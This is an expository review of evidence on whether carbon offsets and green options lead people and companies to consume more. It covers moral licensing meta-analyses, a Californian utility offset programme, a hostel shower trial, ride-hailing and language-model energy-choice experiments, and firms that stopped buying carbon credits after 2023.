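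Ferguson and colleagues also combined 132 effects from experiments that began with a bad deed. People reliably compensated in the experiments that measured good behaviour afterwards, with an effect size of 0.27, but not in those that measured bad behaviour. This suggests that a traveller who feels guilty about flying is more likely to buy a carbon credit than to cancel the next trip.

Current theories do not explain these results well, as Ferguson and colleagues acknowledge. Moral credits should license a smaller donation as easily as a small theft. The same method has also produced opposite results in different studies. Aquino and colleagues found that people behaved more generously after writing about having moral traits, whereas Sachdeva's participants became less generous after the same kind of task, and Blanken's did not change. Rotella and Barclay repeated Conway and Peetz's experiment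 on recalling recent good deeds and found that recalling them increased donations. This weakens the case that a recent, concrete purchase such as a carbon credit is especially likely to cause licensing.

### Whether anybody is watching

Licensing might depend on being observed. Someone who has just shown an observer that they are generous may be able to act a little less generously without losing their reputation, since a reputation is probably easier to keep than to build. If so, licensing should be strong when others can see what participants do and weak when nobody can. This would also explain why the effect disappeared from experiments as psychologists moved them online.

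Rotella and her co-authors tested this idea in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, whose final version appeared in July 2025, by combining 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders rated how much others could observe the participants. Those alone in a laboratory or online counted as unobserved, those in a shared classroom as partly observed, and those who answered directly to an experimenter as explicitly observed. To correct for publication bias, the researchers averaged the results of 36 statistical models with different assumptions about the effect, the variation between studies and the form of the bias.

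| Degree of observation | Effect size before correction | Effect size after correction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | about −0.01 |
| Some | 0.27 | −0.01 |
| Explicit | 0.65 | 0.51 |

For explicitly observed participants, the data were about nine times more likely if licensing existed than if it did not. The evidence that licensing is absent without observers is less clear. The abstract calls it moderate and reports that the data were about nine times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. But the ratio in the detailed results is just under three, which counts as weak on the paper's scale.

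Other comparisons support the same conclusion. In-person experiments had an average effect of 0.30 before correction, against 0.07 online. When Rotella and her co-authors controlled for publication status and location, observation still predicted larger effects. Location no longer predicted effect size once they controlled for observation. Licensing was no stronger when the later act was morally ambiguous, although the moral credentials account predicts it would be. Nor did it matter whether the good and bad acts belonged to the same domain. If that held for offsets, someone licensed by buying a carbon credit might be as likely to behave worse in an unrelated area as to fly more, contrary to what the guilt explanation predicts.

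A lack of observers could explain some of the failed replications, but probably not all of them. It fits the online studies by Xiao's and Donnelly's teams, but fits less well with the two laboratory replications in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, which also found no licensing. Donnelly's team chose experiments that could run as online surveys, and where the original participants had also filled in a questionnaire alone, the lack of an observer cannot explain the change in results. Publication bias can explain the drop in those cases, and Rotella and her co-authors found strong signs of it in the unobserved studies. Published experiments had an average effect size of 0.26, compared with 0.02 for unpublished ones.

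The estimate for observed participants comes from only 11 effects and 546 people, or about 25 people per group. Publication bias inflates the results of small studies most, and it is hard to detect among so few studies. The confidence interval around 0.51 runs from 0.00 to 0.79. When the researchers changed their models' starting assumptions, the estimate ranged from 0.22 to 0.47, and in one of six checks the evidence for licensing disappeared.

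The comparison is also between different studies, not between people randomly assigned to be observed or left alone. Experiments in which participants answer to an experimenter may differ from online surveys in other ways, such as how seriously people take the first task or how real a good deed feels when done face to face. Rotella and her co-authors accept that their results are correlational, and they had too few studies to test how observation combines with other features.

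If observation does matter, it makes a difference whether people buy offsets in public or in private. A traveller who adds a credit to a ticket at home has no audience, so reputation gives them no reason to fly more, whereas a company that publicises its offsets or its spending on AI safety does have an audience. But guilt relief needs no observer, and licensing experiments generally did not test it. A null result among unobserved participants therefore does not show that a private carbon credit causes no rebound.

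A fairly cheap experiment could test the role of observation directly by randomly assigning people to do a good deed or a neutral task, and to be watched or left alone throughout. If the true effect were 0.51 with an observer and zero without one, about 120 people in each of the four groups would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Monin and Miller's third experiment came closest to this design, but it was far too small to settle the question.

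## A Californian utility that offset its customers' electricity

A Californian electricity programme comes closer to testing real offsets than any of the licensing experiments. In June 2007, Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large utility, launched ClimateSmart, which offset all the greenhouse gas emissions from a household's electricity for an extra $0.00254 per kilowatt-hour (kWh). PG&E spent the money on projects such as capturing methane from landfills and reducing logging in Californian forests.

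In *Does Absolution Promote Sin?*, Harding and Rapson (2018) used PG&E's billing records to test whether households used more electricity after joining its offset program. Households in the sample paid about $1.35 a month for the offsets, which made their electricity about 1.6% more expensive. The paper's main finding is that use rose by 1 to 3%, which the higher price cannot explain. But the evidence that the increase lasted is weak, and households chose when to join, so something else may have caused it.

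### What happened to electricity use

About 30,000 of PG&E's 6 million potential customers joined. Harding and Rapson studied 748 households that joined between August 2008 and November 2009 and 13,449 that never joined, using monthly bills from June 2006 to December 2010. They chose households that joined in this period because PG&E was no longer contacting people directly, so these households had to find the programme and sign up themselves. On average, the joiners were younger and richer than other customers, and they used less electricity even before joining (598 kWh a month, against 635). Marketing data listed 18% of them as interested in environmental issues, against 10% of the others.

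Because the groups differed from the start, Harding and Rapson compared changes in electricity use rather than levels. Their long-run estimate compares each household's average use before and after joining, adjusting for changes in everyone else's use over the same months. Their short-run estimate uses only the month-to-month change when a household joined. The table shows both estimates, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

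| Households | Change in the first month | Long-run change |
|---|---|---|
| All joiners | 1.8% (0.0 to 3.6) | 0.6% (−1.0 to 2.2) |
| Youngest group | 6.0% (1.3 to 10.7) | 2.4% (−0.7 to 5.5) |
| Lowest-income group | −4.0% (−16.5 to 8.5) | 11.6% (1.4 to 21.8) |

For the average joiner, 1.8% is about 11 kWh a month. The result is borderline, significant at the 5% level according to the paper's text but only at the 10% level according to its table. The long-run estimate is close to zero, though its confidence interval includes a lasting rise of 1.8%. That estimate also covers 2010, when the programme was dormant. If PG&E stopped buying offsets for existing members that year, the estimate mixes months with and without offsets.

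The figures for particular groups are weaker evidence than they look. Harding and Rapson divided households by age, income and size of home into ten groups, which gave twenty estimates. If joining had no effect on anyone, we would still expect about one of the twenty to be significant at the 5% level, and two were. The low-income result is especially doubtful because the same households seem to have used less electricity in their first month.

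Harding and Rapson also ran an event study, which lines up the bills by months before or after joining instead of by calendar date. Relative to other customers, households cut their use by about 4% over the six months before they joined. Their use then rose by about 3% and stayed near that level for the next six months. Later estimates are too imprecise to be useful. The rise mostly returned households' use to its level half a year before they joined, which is consistent with the lack of a clear long-run effect.

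### Whether joining caused the rise

Everyone in the programme had volunteered, which suits the study because we want to know about rebound among people who choose to buy offsets. But they also chose when to join, which makes it harder to tell whether the offsets caused their electricity use to rise. For example, a family about to buy an air conditioner might feel bad about it and sign up for ClimateSmart. Their use would go up after they joined, but it would have gone up anyway. Harding and Rapson accept that they cannot rule this out, although they think it simpler to suppose that the offsets caused the rise.

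The fall in use before joining makes the rise harder to interpret. PG&E was advertising at the time that a typical Californian home emits as much greenhouse gas in a year as an SUV. A household might have responded by saving electricity for a few months, then grown tired of the effort and bought offsets instead. Harding and Rapson point out that if the household would otherwise have kept cutting back, the true effect is larger than 3%. But people often give up on saving electricity without buying offsets, and if these households were about to give up anyway, the true effect could be zero. The fall may also be due to chance, since the test for a trend before joining gave a p-value of 0.15.

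Several checks support the result but do not settle whether joining caused the rise. Harding and Rapson gave randomly chosen joiners false joining dates and found almost no rise, on average, at those dates, so their method does not produce a rise where none exists. Because the false dates were random, this check cannot rule out that households chose to join when their use was about to rise anyway. Harding and Rapson also found that age, income and other characteristics explained at most 2% of the variation in when households joined. This makes it less likely that, for example, young families all joined just before a season in which they use more power, but it would not reveal households that joined when they were about to buy an air conditioner.

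Seasonal patterns are another concern, because electricity use depends heavily on the weather. The first-month estimate stayed at 1.8% when Harding and Rapson allowed each county its own seasonal pattern. In a larger sample that included more households with incomplete records, it was 1.5%, and it fell to 1.3% and was no longer statistically significant when they allowed each climate zone its own changes over time. When they allowed every household its own seasonal pattern, the results were "essentially noise". They argue that this last model leaves too little variation to measure anything. That is reasonable with only four and a half years of bills, but it means they could not rule out seasonal habits particular to each household.

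The bias could also hide some of the rebound. Harding and Rapson give the example of a newspaper story about climate change, which might prompt a household to join without directly affecting its electricity use. But such a story could also persuade people to turn off more lights.

A utility could separate these explanations by inviting a random selection of customers to join and comparing everyone it invited with everyone it did not. This works only if enough people accept. Harding and Rapson mention that one of them once sent 50,000 letters encouraging a utility's customers to sign up for green power, and nobody signed up.

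### Why a household might use more without moral licensing

Even if the offsets did cause the rise, moral licensing need not be the explanation. Harding and Rapson give a simple economic model in which a household uses more electricity because the offset changes the cost of using it. Suppose electricity costs p per kWh and the household also minds the damage each kWh does to the climate. The household's guilt cost, g, is the amount it would pay to avoid the damage from one more kWh.

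Without an offset, the household keeps using electricity until the benefit of one more kWh, written u′(x), only just covers both costs:

u′(x) = p + g.

With the offset, the damage is gone and the household pays a fee, f, instead:

u′(x) = p + f.

Each additional kWh is worth less to the household than the one before, so if f is smaller than g, the household will use more electricity until the benefit of another kWh falls to the new, lower cost. If f is larger than g, it will use less. But if guilt is the only reason to join, a household will join only when f is smaller than g, so everyone who joins will use more.

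We can check whether this could explain a rise of 1 to 3%. PG&E's fee was equivalent to $9.71 per ton of carbon dioxide, while common estimates of the damage, according to Harding and Rapson, were $30 to $50. A household that cared about all this damage would feel guilt equivalent to a charge of about 0.8 to 1.3 cents per kWh, which joining would replace with a fee of 0.25 cents. Joiners paid about 16 cents per kWh for electricity, so their total cost per kWh, including guilt, would fall by 3 to 6%. If we assume that a 10% fall in cost raises use by 3%, the household would use about 1 to 2% more electricity.

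This household has less reason to save electricity once it believes PG&E is cancelling the damage, but it has not become less moral. It is right to use more if the credits are good, because the extra electricity then adds nothing to total emissions. If the credits are bad, the household does harm by mistake, not because it feels it has earned the right to.

Licensing and the economic model lead to different predictions. In the model, the rise in electricity use should last as long as the household pays the fee and believes in the credits. If people felt licensed by the act of signing up, the effect might wear off as they forgot about a charge of $1.35 on a bill of nearly $100. The rise seems to have faded, which would slightly favour licensing, but the long-run estimates are too imprecise to be sure. In the model, people who care more about the climate should also increase their use more.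 The main breakdowns were by age, income and home size, so they do not test this directly.

The size of the fee also matters, because a cheap offset attracts more people and gives each of them more reason to use more electricity. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, describes a green electricity programme in Traverse City, Michigan, that charged an extra 1.58 cents per kWh, about six times as much as ClimateSmart. A household with a guilt cost of 1 cent per kWh would join ClimateSmart and use more electricity, but it would not join the Michigan programme. A household with a guilt cost of 2 cents would join either, and its cost per kWh, including guilt, would fall by about 1.7 cents in California but only 0.4 cents in Michigan.

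### Why people buy offsets at all

The model assumes that people want to cancel their own emissions. The standard economic theory of donations makes this puzzling. In that theory, people give because they want more of a shared good, such as clean air. As the population grows, each person can rely more on others, so the average gift shrinks towards zero. Kotchen (2007), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods for Bads*, showed that this prediction changes when people's own consumption damages the shared good.

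In one of Kotchen's examples, 200 identical people each have $100 to divide between private consumption and donations to the environment. If consumption does no damage, each person gives 50 cents. If each dollar of consumption does a dollar's worth of damage, each gives $50.25, which cancels the $49.75 of damage they do and leaves the same 50-cent surplus. As the population grows, the surplus shrinks towards zero, but people keep paying to cancel their own damage, much as a carbon-neutral household does. When people differ in wealth and in how much they care about the environment, some buy no offsets and others cancel more than they emit, so total emissions can go up or down.

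Kotchen's theory also implies that making a product cleaner can fail to help the environment. Suppose that each dollar of consumption in the example did two dollars' worth of damage and new technology halved that damage. People would cut their donations from $66.83 to $50.25 and spend the difference on themselves, so consumption would rise by half and the environment would be no better off. With other preferences, it could end up worse. This rebound happens because people who were paying to cancel their damage now have less of it to cancel.

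However, *Offsetting versus Mitigation Activities to Reduce CO2 Emissions* extends the theory and shows that offsets can reduce net pollution without necessarily raising consumption of the polluting good. Whether people use more depends on how much they were holding back before, and we can only learn that from data.

### A fine for late parents and green power in Memphis

In one well-known case, a small payment seems to have replaced a moral restraint. Gneezy and Rustichini, in *A Fine Is a Price*, studied parents who collected their children late from day care, which forced a teacher to stay after closing time. The study covered ten private centres in Haifa, Israel, according to a summary by the Fines and Fees Justice Center. Six of them introduced a fine for lateness, and more parents came late after it began. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, describe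 the usual explanation, which is that parents treated the fine as a price for the teacher's extra time.

With both ClimateSmart and the Haifa fine, people did more of something after it became more expensive. The evidence from Haifa is stronger on causation, because parents did not choose whether their centre would have a fine. But the fine was a penalty, not an offset, and Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that penalties can change what people know about their situation. For example, parents could infer from a small fine that lateness is not very serious.

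Parents also went on arriving late after the centres dropped the fine. In the economic model of ClimateSmart, households should feel guilty again once the programme ends, and their electricity use should fall to its old level. But if they behaved like the parents in Haifa, they would keep using more electricity after PG&E stopped offsetting the emissions, and nobody would think of the resulting harm as an effect of the offsets.

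*The Behavioral Response to Voluntary Provision of an Environmental Public Good* by Jacobsen, Kotchen and Vandenbergh (2012) examines the closest comparison, a green power programme in Memphis. Only the households that bought the least green power went on to use more electricity. Harding and Rapson cite the study as a sign that more than ordinary economic motives may be involved. Households that used a lot of electricity were more likely to join and bought more green power when they did, as we would expect if people were compensating for their own emissions.

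The increase among the smallest buyers in Memphis is harder to explain with the economic model than the one in California. ClimateSmart covered every kWh, including the extra ones, but a block of green power in Memphis covered a fixed amount, so using more electricity still added to emissions. A household might mind those emissions less if it felt its total was now acceptably low, but then households that bought more blocks should have increased their use at least as much, and they did not increase it at all.

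Licensing could explain the pattern if a token purchase made people feel they had done their part. Jacobsen and colleagues describe the smallest buyers as having a "buy-in" mentality. But people who bought more may have been more committed to the environment, and would not have increased their use even if they had bought only one block. The study compared participants with non-participants, and early joiners with later ones, but households chose when to join and how much to buy. We therefore cannot tell from it whether persuading the smallest buyers to purchase a second block would have stopped the increase.

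### How bad the credits would have to be

ClimateSmart's offsets grew with electricity use, so the programme would have raised net emissions only if the rebound exceeded q/(1 − q), where q is the share of emissions that the credits actually cancelled. At a rebound of 1.8%, the credits would have had to cancel less than about 1.8% of emissions for this to happen. At the largest estimated rebounds, that threshold rises to about 6% for the youngest households and 10% for the poorest.

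PG&E's credits were probably much better than that. An independent body, the Climate Action Reserve, certified the projects, and Harding and Rapson report that people generally regarded the credits as very high quality. But they also warn that it is almost impossible to verify whether a project would have gone ahead without the money from offsets. A landfill owner who had already decided to capture methane could still sell credits for it, and an inspector would see the same equipment there as at a landfill that needed the money.

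Bad credits would increase emissions much more than the rebound would. PG&E's prices imply that the average joiner's electricity produced about 142 kg of carbon dioxide a month. If the credits cancelled only half of this, 71 kg would remain, and a rebound of 1.8% would add about 1 kg. The household would still be responsible for about half as much carbon dioxide as before it joined. This calculation leaves out other changes in the household's behavior, such as driving more, because the bills covered only electricity.

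## A youth hostel that offset its guests' showers, and later trials

Households chose whether to join ClimateSmart, so we cannot be sure that the offsets caused the 1 to 3% rise in their electricity use. A trial at a youth hostel in Nuremberg, Germany, gave stronger evidence because it randomly selected which guests learned that the hostel was offsetting their emissions. Günther, Staake and colleagues (2020), in *The behavioral response to a corporate carbon offset program*, measured 9,999 showers there over eight weeks. Guests who learned of the offset used 5.4 to 15.5% more than the control group, unless a display also showed them their consumption while they showered.

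### What the guests saw and did

Each bathroom had a meter with a small display and a sticker on the shower wall. According to Günther's *Inducing behavior change with the help of information systems* (2024), one version of the sticker said only that showering uses a lot of resources. The other added that the guest's shower was climate-neutral because the hostel contributed to a green project that offset the emissions. The display showed either the water temperature alone or the guest's consumption in real time. The researchers randomly assigned the four combinations to rooms, after grouping the rooms by floor and number of beds in case conditions such as water pressure differed.

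The table shows the average energy per shower, calculated from the control group's average and the estimated differences between the groups.

| Sticker | Display shows temperature only | Display shows live consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Showering uses a lot of resources | 1.13 kWh (control) | 1.09 kWh |
| The same, plus the offset | 1.31 kWh | 1.09 kWh |

Announcing the offset raised consumption by 0.175 kWh, or 15.5%, with the plain display, but made a difference of only 0.002 kWh with live feedback. The standard error of the second comparison is large enough that a rise of about 4% remains possible.

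The top of the published range, 15.5%, is the simple difference between two groups, with a confidence interval of about 11 to 20%. The bottom, 5.4%, falls below that interval, so the range must come from analysing the data in more than one way. The analyses may have included different showers, since the dissertation counts 8,892 and the article 9,999. The choice of comparison also matters. For example, averaging the effect of the offset over guests with and without live feedback lowers it to about 8%.

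### Reasons for caution

The confidence interval is probably too narrow. The researchers randomised rooms, but the main test treats every shower as a separate observation. Guests who share a room may have similar habits, and one guest may shower several times. If each room contributed 100 showers and these were even slightly alike (a correlation of 0.05), the interval around 15.5% would widen to about 5 to 26%, which still excludes zero but leaves the size of the effect much less certain.

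The control group may also have used unusually little energy by chance. In the rooms without the offset message, live feedback reduced consumption by only 4%, much less than it usually does. Goette and Lim (2026), in *Testing for Spillovers in Resource Conservation*, found that it cut shower water use by 15.9% in student residences in Singapore. If feedback had the same proportional effect on energy in Nuremberg, the control group should have used about 1.29 kWh per shower, almost as much as the guests who learned of the offset. Nearly all of the apparent rebound would then be due to chance in which rooms were assigned to the control group. But hostel guests may respond less to feedback than students do, so this is a reason to repeat the trial with more rooms rather than dismiss it.

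Another complication is that every guest saw a sticker. Even the control group read that showering uses a lot of resources, which may have made them more careful. If so, the offset message might only have cancelled that effect, and guests who saw it might have used no more than they would have without any sticker. Other evidence makes this less likely. In a separate trial in student dormitories in Bamberg, Günther found that environmental appeals sent by text message had no measurable effect on showers, and Goette and Lim cite an earlier study in which conservation posters did not work either.

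### More consumption without a good deed

The guests had not paid for the offset or done anything else to earn moral credits. The hostel had arranged everything, and they only read about it on a sticker. They also had not shown good character by choosing a climate-friendly hostel, since chance determined which of them read about the offset in the shower. If the rise is real, relief from guilt explains it better than moral licensing does.

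Günther bases a similar explanation on the norm activation model, a theory of why people make sacrifices for others. According to this theory, people who know about a problem may come to feel responsible for it, then feel obliged to act, and finally do so. A guest who believes the hostel has already cancelled the emissions can be as worried about climate change as before, but no longer sees how a shorter shower would help. However, the meters recorded only consumption, so this mechanism is an inference. Guests might also have taken the sticker as a sign that the hostel did not mind long showers.

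The economic model used for ClimateSmart suggests why the effect might be larger in a hostel than in a home. Hostel guests pay nothing extra for hot water, so the price drops out, and only guilt, g, and the value of their time, t, limit the shower:

u′(x) = t + g.

After the announcement, the guilt about emissions disappears and the guest pays no fee in its place:

u′(x) = t.

PG&E's customers paid for the electricity they used, so guilt was only a small additional reason to use less. Hostel guests pay nothing extra for a longer shower, so guilt may be the main reason a guest who is in no hurry keeps it short. We might therefore expect larger rebounds where an organisation pays for both the resource and the offset, as with free office heating or flights on a company account. The trial did not include either case.

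Even with a 15.5% rebound, an offset covering all showers, including the extra consumption, would have raised net emissions only if it cancelled less than about 13% of the showers' emissions. With a 5.4% rebound, the threshold falls to about 5%. But the project was meant to make up for carbon dioxide, not water, so even a perfect carbon offset would not have made up for the extra water use.

The trial also shows that an organisation's offset can change the behaviour of people who had no say in it. A company that counts only its own emissions and credits could miss this effect. University of Bamberg's *Sebastian Günther et al. publish article in Global Environmental Change* lists the ride-hailing company Lyft and the parcel carrier DPD among firms that offered customers climate-neutral services. It is unknown whether their customers reacted as the hostel's guests did, and employees might react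 differently from either group.

### Live feedback as a remedy

The live display apparently prevented the rebound even though it gave guests no reason to doubt the offset. Günther suggests that watching the numbers rise reminded guests that they were still using something valuable and made them feel responsible again. It may simply be that people pay little attention to how long they shower, and the display made them notice. Both explanations would explain why guests with the display used the same amount whichever sticker they saw.

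Other trials confirm that such displays reduce consumption, though none involved an offset. In a field experiment with about 1,000 participants, Andor, Goette and colleagues (2023) found that live feedback cut water use per shower by 28.8%, three times as much as reports comparing participants with other people. *Beyond the Margin* (2026) gives a saving of 7 litres and 0.375 kWh per shower. At that ratio of energy to water, the extra energy used in the Nuremberg hostel amounted to about three litres of hot water.

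Feedback may become less effective over time. The dormitory trial in Bamberg covered 20,830 showers by 326 students. Feedback reports after each shower cut energy use by 15.4%, and adding a live display seemed to help a little more. When the researchers withdrew the reports and left only the live display, students who had never received appeals or financial incentives seemed to stop saving energy, although that estimate is very imprecise. Hostel guests change often, so each has less time to get used to a display.

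The remedy also requires something that can be measured during the activity. A guest can turn off the tap mid-shower, but a passenger who sees a flight's emissions rising on a screen can do nothing about them until the next booking.

### Saving water and using more electricity

In the hostel, any rebound occurred in the same activity that the offset covered. Moral credits could also lead people to do harm in other activities, and several field trials have looked for this by encouraging people to save one resource and metering another. In the best-known trial, Tiefenbeck and colleagues (2013) gave residents weekly feedback on their water use to encourage them to save water, but their electricity consumption rose. Goette and Lim describe this as consistent with moral licensing. The trial measured real behaviour, and saving water is a good deed, unlike reading a sticker as the hostel's guests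 did.

Most later trials did not replicate this result. According to Goette and Lim, Jessoe and colleagues found that a water-saving campaign also reduced energy use in summer, and Carlsson and colleagues found a reduction only among households that already used water efficiently. When Goetz and colleagues encouraged people to save hot water, electricity use did not change, but people used much less energy to heat their rooms, which looks more like moral consistency than licensing.

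Goette and Lim's own experiment is one of the most informative because it was large and the residents did not know they were in a study. It covered about 2,200 people in four residential colleges in Singapore from August to December 2021. Some bathrooms had shower heads that turned from green to yellow, orange and then red as water use rose, and blinked red after 24 litres. Others had posters ranking the bathroom's water use against that of similar bathrooms. Other posters ranked air-conditioning use instead. The researchers measured both water and air-conditioning use, so they could look for spillovers in either direction.

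The coloured lights cut shower water by 15.9% and the water posters by 3.5%, but neither affected air-conditioning use. The air-conditioning posters had no effect on water or air-conditioning use. Live feedback tends to save more than weekly reports of the kind Tiefenbeck's team used, so if people who saved water felt licensed to waste electricity, these shower heads should have made the effect easier to detect. Goette and Lim describe their null estimates as precise.

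This is strong evidence against a large spillover between showering and air conditioning, but weaker evidence against licensing in general. Residents paid for air conditioning by the minute, so they had a reason to limit it however virtuous they felt. Someone who turns off the tap because a light has gone red may also not feel that they have done anything good. There was a hint of licensing within showering, since the posters had less effect on bathrooms that ranked well. The residents who used those bathrooms may have felt they had done enough, or they may have had less water left to save.

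### Separating economic from moral compensation

Mathex, Ibanez and Préget (2023), in *Distinguishing economic and moral compensation in the rebound effect*, tried to isolate licensing from the other reasons people might consume more. In their model, a person divides a budget between their own consumption, x, and a contribution to the environment, y. Each unit of consumption does damage δ, so the person's net impact on the environment is

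g = y − δx.

The person cares about their consumption, the overall state of the environment, G, and their own impact on it:

U = u₁(x) + u₂(G) + λu₃(g).

Here λ is the weight a person places on their own impact. As in Kotchen's theory, if cleaner technology reduces δ, the person contributes less and consumes more. Mathex and colleagues call this economic compensation. In moral licensing, an earlier good deed reduces λ, so the person cares less about the same amount of damage. In moral cleansing, an earlier bad deed raises λ.

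A hostel guest who believes in the offset thinks that δ is now zero, so that their impact no longer depends on how long they shower. They therefore have no climate-related reason to stop, however much they care. In this model, the Nuremberg result is economic compensation even though no price changed, and it could occur without licensing.

Mathex and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment with 1,622 participants. Greater efficiency produced a rebound through economic compensation, but they found no moral licensing. Participants with strong environmental attitudes acted consistently after a good deed. They also found evidence of moral cleansing, which made the rebound smaller. Participants made these choices in an online task, so the experiment could not measure how much either effect would change a household's electricity bill.

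### Green taxis and efficient AI models

Two experiments presented in 2026 tested what happens when an app offers a greener version of a service. These options are meant to reduce the harm directly instead of offsetting it elsewhere but, like offsets, they might lead people to use the service more.

Zeqiri, Rietzler and Rukzio (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of Eco-Friendly Service Options on Rebound Behavior in Ride-Hailing*, asked 75 people to imagine travelling to meet a friend in a city. Each made 50 choices between walking and taking a car, for distances of half a mile to two miles. Adding an eco-friendly car option marked only with a leaf made participants more likely to take a car instead of walking. When the app also showed an everyday equivalent for the carbon dioxide, or compared the participant with other users, rides increased only on trips longer than about 1.35 miles.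 Rides did not detectably increase when the app awarded points.

Participants said that convenience mattered most, and that they began to use the green option as a justification once the walk seemed annoyingly long. This fits the idea that people look for an excuse when they are already tempted. Two of the more informative labels had a weaker effect, which resembles the hostel result, where live figures seemed to remove the rebound. But the choices were hypothetical, so nobody actually had to walk, and the sample was small. Everyone also saw every version, so participants could have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

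Klesel and Messer's *Good for the Planet, Bad for Me?* (2026) reports an experiment on actual AI use, in which 365 participants could choose between a large language model and a smaller one that needs less energy. Showing participants how much energy the models used multiplied the odds of choosing the small one by more than 12. If 20% would otherwise have chosen it, that would raise the share to about 75%. Participants who chose the small model prompted it about as much as others prompted the large one, so the experiment found no sign that a green choice led to heavier use.

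However, this compares people who chose different models, and those who picked the small model may have been lighter users to begin with. They also reported lower satisfaction and thought the quality was worse, which could have discouraged them from prompting and hidden a rebound. If the researchers assigned the energy information at random, comparing everyone who saw it with everyone who did not would avoid the first problem. Because the information changed so many people's choice of model, a large rebound should show up as more prompting in the whole group that saw it.

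## Companies that stopped buying carbon credits after 2023

A company that buys carbon credits may put off replacing a boiler or a fleet of lorries, which matters far more for the climate than the longer showers that guests at the Nuremberg hostel could take. If credits weaken the pressure to make such changes, companies that stop buying them should start to cut their own emissions faster. *An Autopsy of the Voluntary Carbon Market* (Panizza, Tripoli and Weder di Mauro, 2026) tested this using a January 2023 press investigation of rainforest credits, which gave many companies a reason to stop. Companies that stopped buying credits reduced their direct emissions by about 19% relative to companies that kept buying. But the typical company's credits covered only a few per cent of its emissions, so it is doubtful that giving them up caused such a large cut.

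### How companies use carbon credits

In the voluntary carbon market, companies and individuals buy credits that no law requires. Each credit represents one tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other greenhouse gases, that a project claims to have avoided or removed. Registries such as Verra and Gold Standard set the rules and issue the credits. To count a credit against its own emissions, a company has the registry retire it so that nobody else can use it.

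Most offset projects avoid emissions instead of removing carbon from the air. Panizza and colleagues point out that when a company emits a tonne and pays someone else to avoid a tonne, total emissions fall from two tonnes to one, not to zero. Credits are also plentiful. Developers had issued about 5 billion by 2025, and nearly 3.5 billion of those had not been retired.

In *Carbon Offsets*, Kim, Li and Wu (2026) matched the records of four registries to publicly listed companies to find out which ones use credits. Service and financial companies, which emit little, retired almost one credit for every tonne of their direct emissions, while oil, utility and transport companies offset almost none of theirs. About 70% of the retired credits cost less than $4, and cutting a tonne of emissions inside the company cost on average forty times as much as buying a credit.

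Kim and colleagues also studied how companies responded when the rating agency Sustainalytics changed its environmental, social and governance scoring at the end of 2018, which lowered some companies' rankings even though they had done nothing differently. Where cutting emissions was expensive, downgraded companies bought more credits, enough to cover an extra 41 to 57% of their direct emissions. Where it was cheap, they tended to cut their own emissions instead. Companies whose boards did not oversee such issues also bought more credits, but not higher-quality ones. Companies that relied on low-quality credits later recovered in the ratings and won back large investors, much like companies that made real cuts.

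Companies therefore seem to treat credits as an alternative to cutting emissions, and raters and investors partly accept them as one. This does not show whether credits raise emissions, because a company that faces very high costs might have cut nothing even without credits.

### The investigation of rainforest credits

On 18 January 2023, the Guardian, Die Zeit and the journalism organisation SourceMaterial published a joint investigation of rainforest carbon credits. The Guardian reported that more than 90% of those from the biggest certifier were worthless.

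Developers of these projects protect forest that they expect somebody to clear. They forecast how much forest would be lost without the project and earn credits for the difference between the forecast and the actual loss. Suppose a developer forecasts a loss of 1,000 hectares, but only 100 would have been lost without the project, and the project reduces this to 50. The developer earns credits for 950 hectares, although the project saved only 50. If every hectare stores the same amount of carbon, the quality of these credits, q, is about 0.05.

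Panizza and colleagues estimate that the average price of a credit, which had been approaching $10, dropped by about $2 that month. The number of credits buyers retired had been growing towards 250 million a year but dropped by about 60 million. Prices of forestry credits fell by 37%, while prices of credits from an older United Nations scheme hardly changed.

The researchers estimate that prices also fell by 43% for renewable energy credits and 54% for energy efficiency credits, neither of which was under investigation. These estimates only partly fit their description of the price falls as concentrated in the credits under investigation. Buyers may have lost faith in credits generally, or something else may have lowered prices around the same time.

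### What happened to the companies that left

Panizza and colleagues used a database that links retired credits to the companies that used them. They counted a company as having left if it retired credits in 2022 but none from February 2023 onwards, and as having stayed if it continued. For some companies, they relied on the companies' own reports to CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data from businesses. CDP also supplied most of the emissions figures, which cover 2017 to 2024.

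The mining company BHP and the car rental company Avis Budget were among those that stopped buying credits, while Shell and Nestlé continued. The companies that stopped were somewhat smaller, with median revenue of $6.0 billion against $9.6 billion, but the two groups were similar in profitability and came from much the same regions and industries. Comparing them is therefore fairer than comparing companies that buy credits with companies that never have.

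The main analysis fits this equation to 2,616 yearly observations:

ln(emissions) = company average + year effect + β × (left × after 2022) + controls.

The company average removes permanent differences between companies, and the year effect removes changes that affected all of them. The controls are revenue, assets, profitability and debt. β is the extra change in emissions at companies that stopped buying credits. For direct emissions it was −0.210, an extra fall of about 19%.

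The table shows this result alongside those for emissions from the electricity and heat a company buys, and from its suppliers and the use of its products. The confidence intervals come from the published test statistics.

| Type of emissions | Change at companies that left, relative to those that stayed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Direct (Scope 1) | −19% | −30% to −6% |
| Purchased energy (Scope 2) | −16% | −33% to +4% |
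| Suppliers and products (Scope 3) | +16% | −23% to +75% |

Only the fall in direct emissions is statistically significant, and Panizza and colleagues conclude that companies responded mainly where they have the most control. The evidence for this conclusion is weak, because the estimated fall in emissions from purchased energy is almost as large. When the researchers classified companies only by what they had told CDP, purchased-energy emissions fell by a statistically significant 34%, and the fall in direct emissions was no longer significant. Total emissions did not change detectably, since suppliers and products account for most of them.

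Emissions in the two groups had followed similar trends before 2023, so the companies that stopped buying credits were not already cutting emissions faster. The result for direct emissions was fairly stable, at 20% when the researchers used only registry records and 14% when they allowed companies six more months to stop.

Companies that reduced their purchases by at least 70% without stopping cut direct emissions by 8%, which was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from a 24% cut to an 11% rise). Panizza and colleagues infer that only stopping altogether matters, but the interval is wide enough that these companies may have responded just as much as those that stopped buying.

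Every company also counts equally in the percentages, so an average cut of 19% does not mean that the group as a whole emitted 19% less. A bank that replaces its heating counts as much as a power company that closes a coal plant. About 41% of the companies that left provide services or finance, and many of these have few direct emissions to cut.

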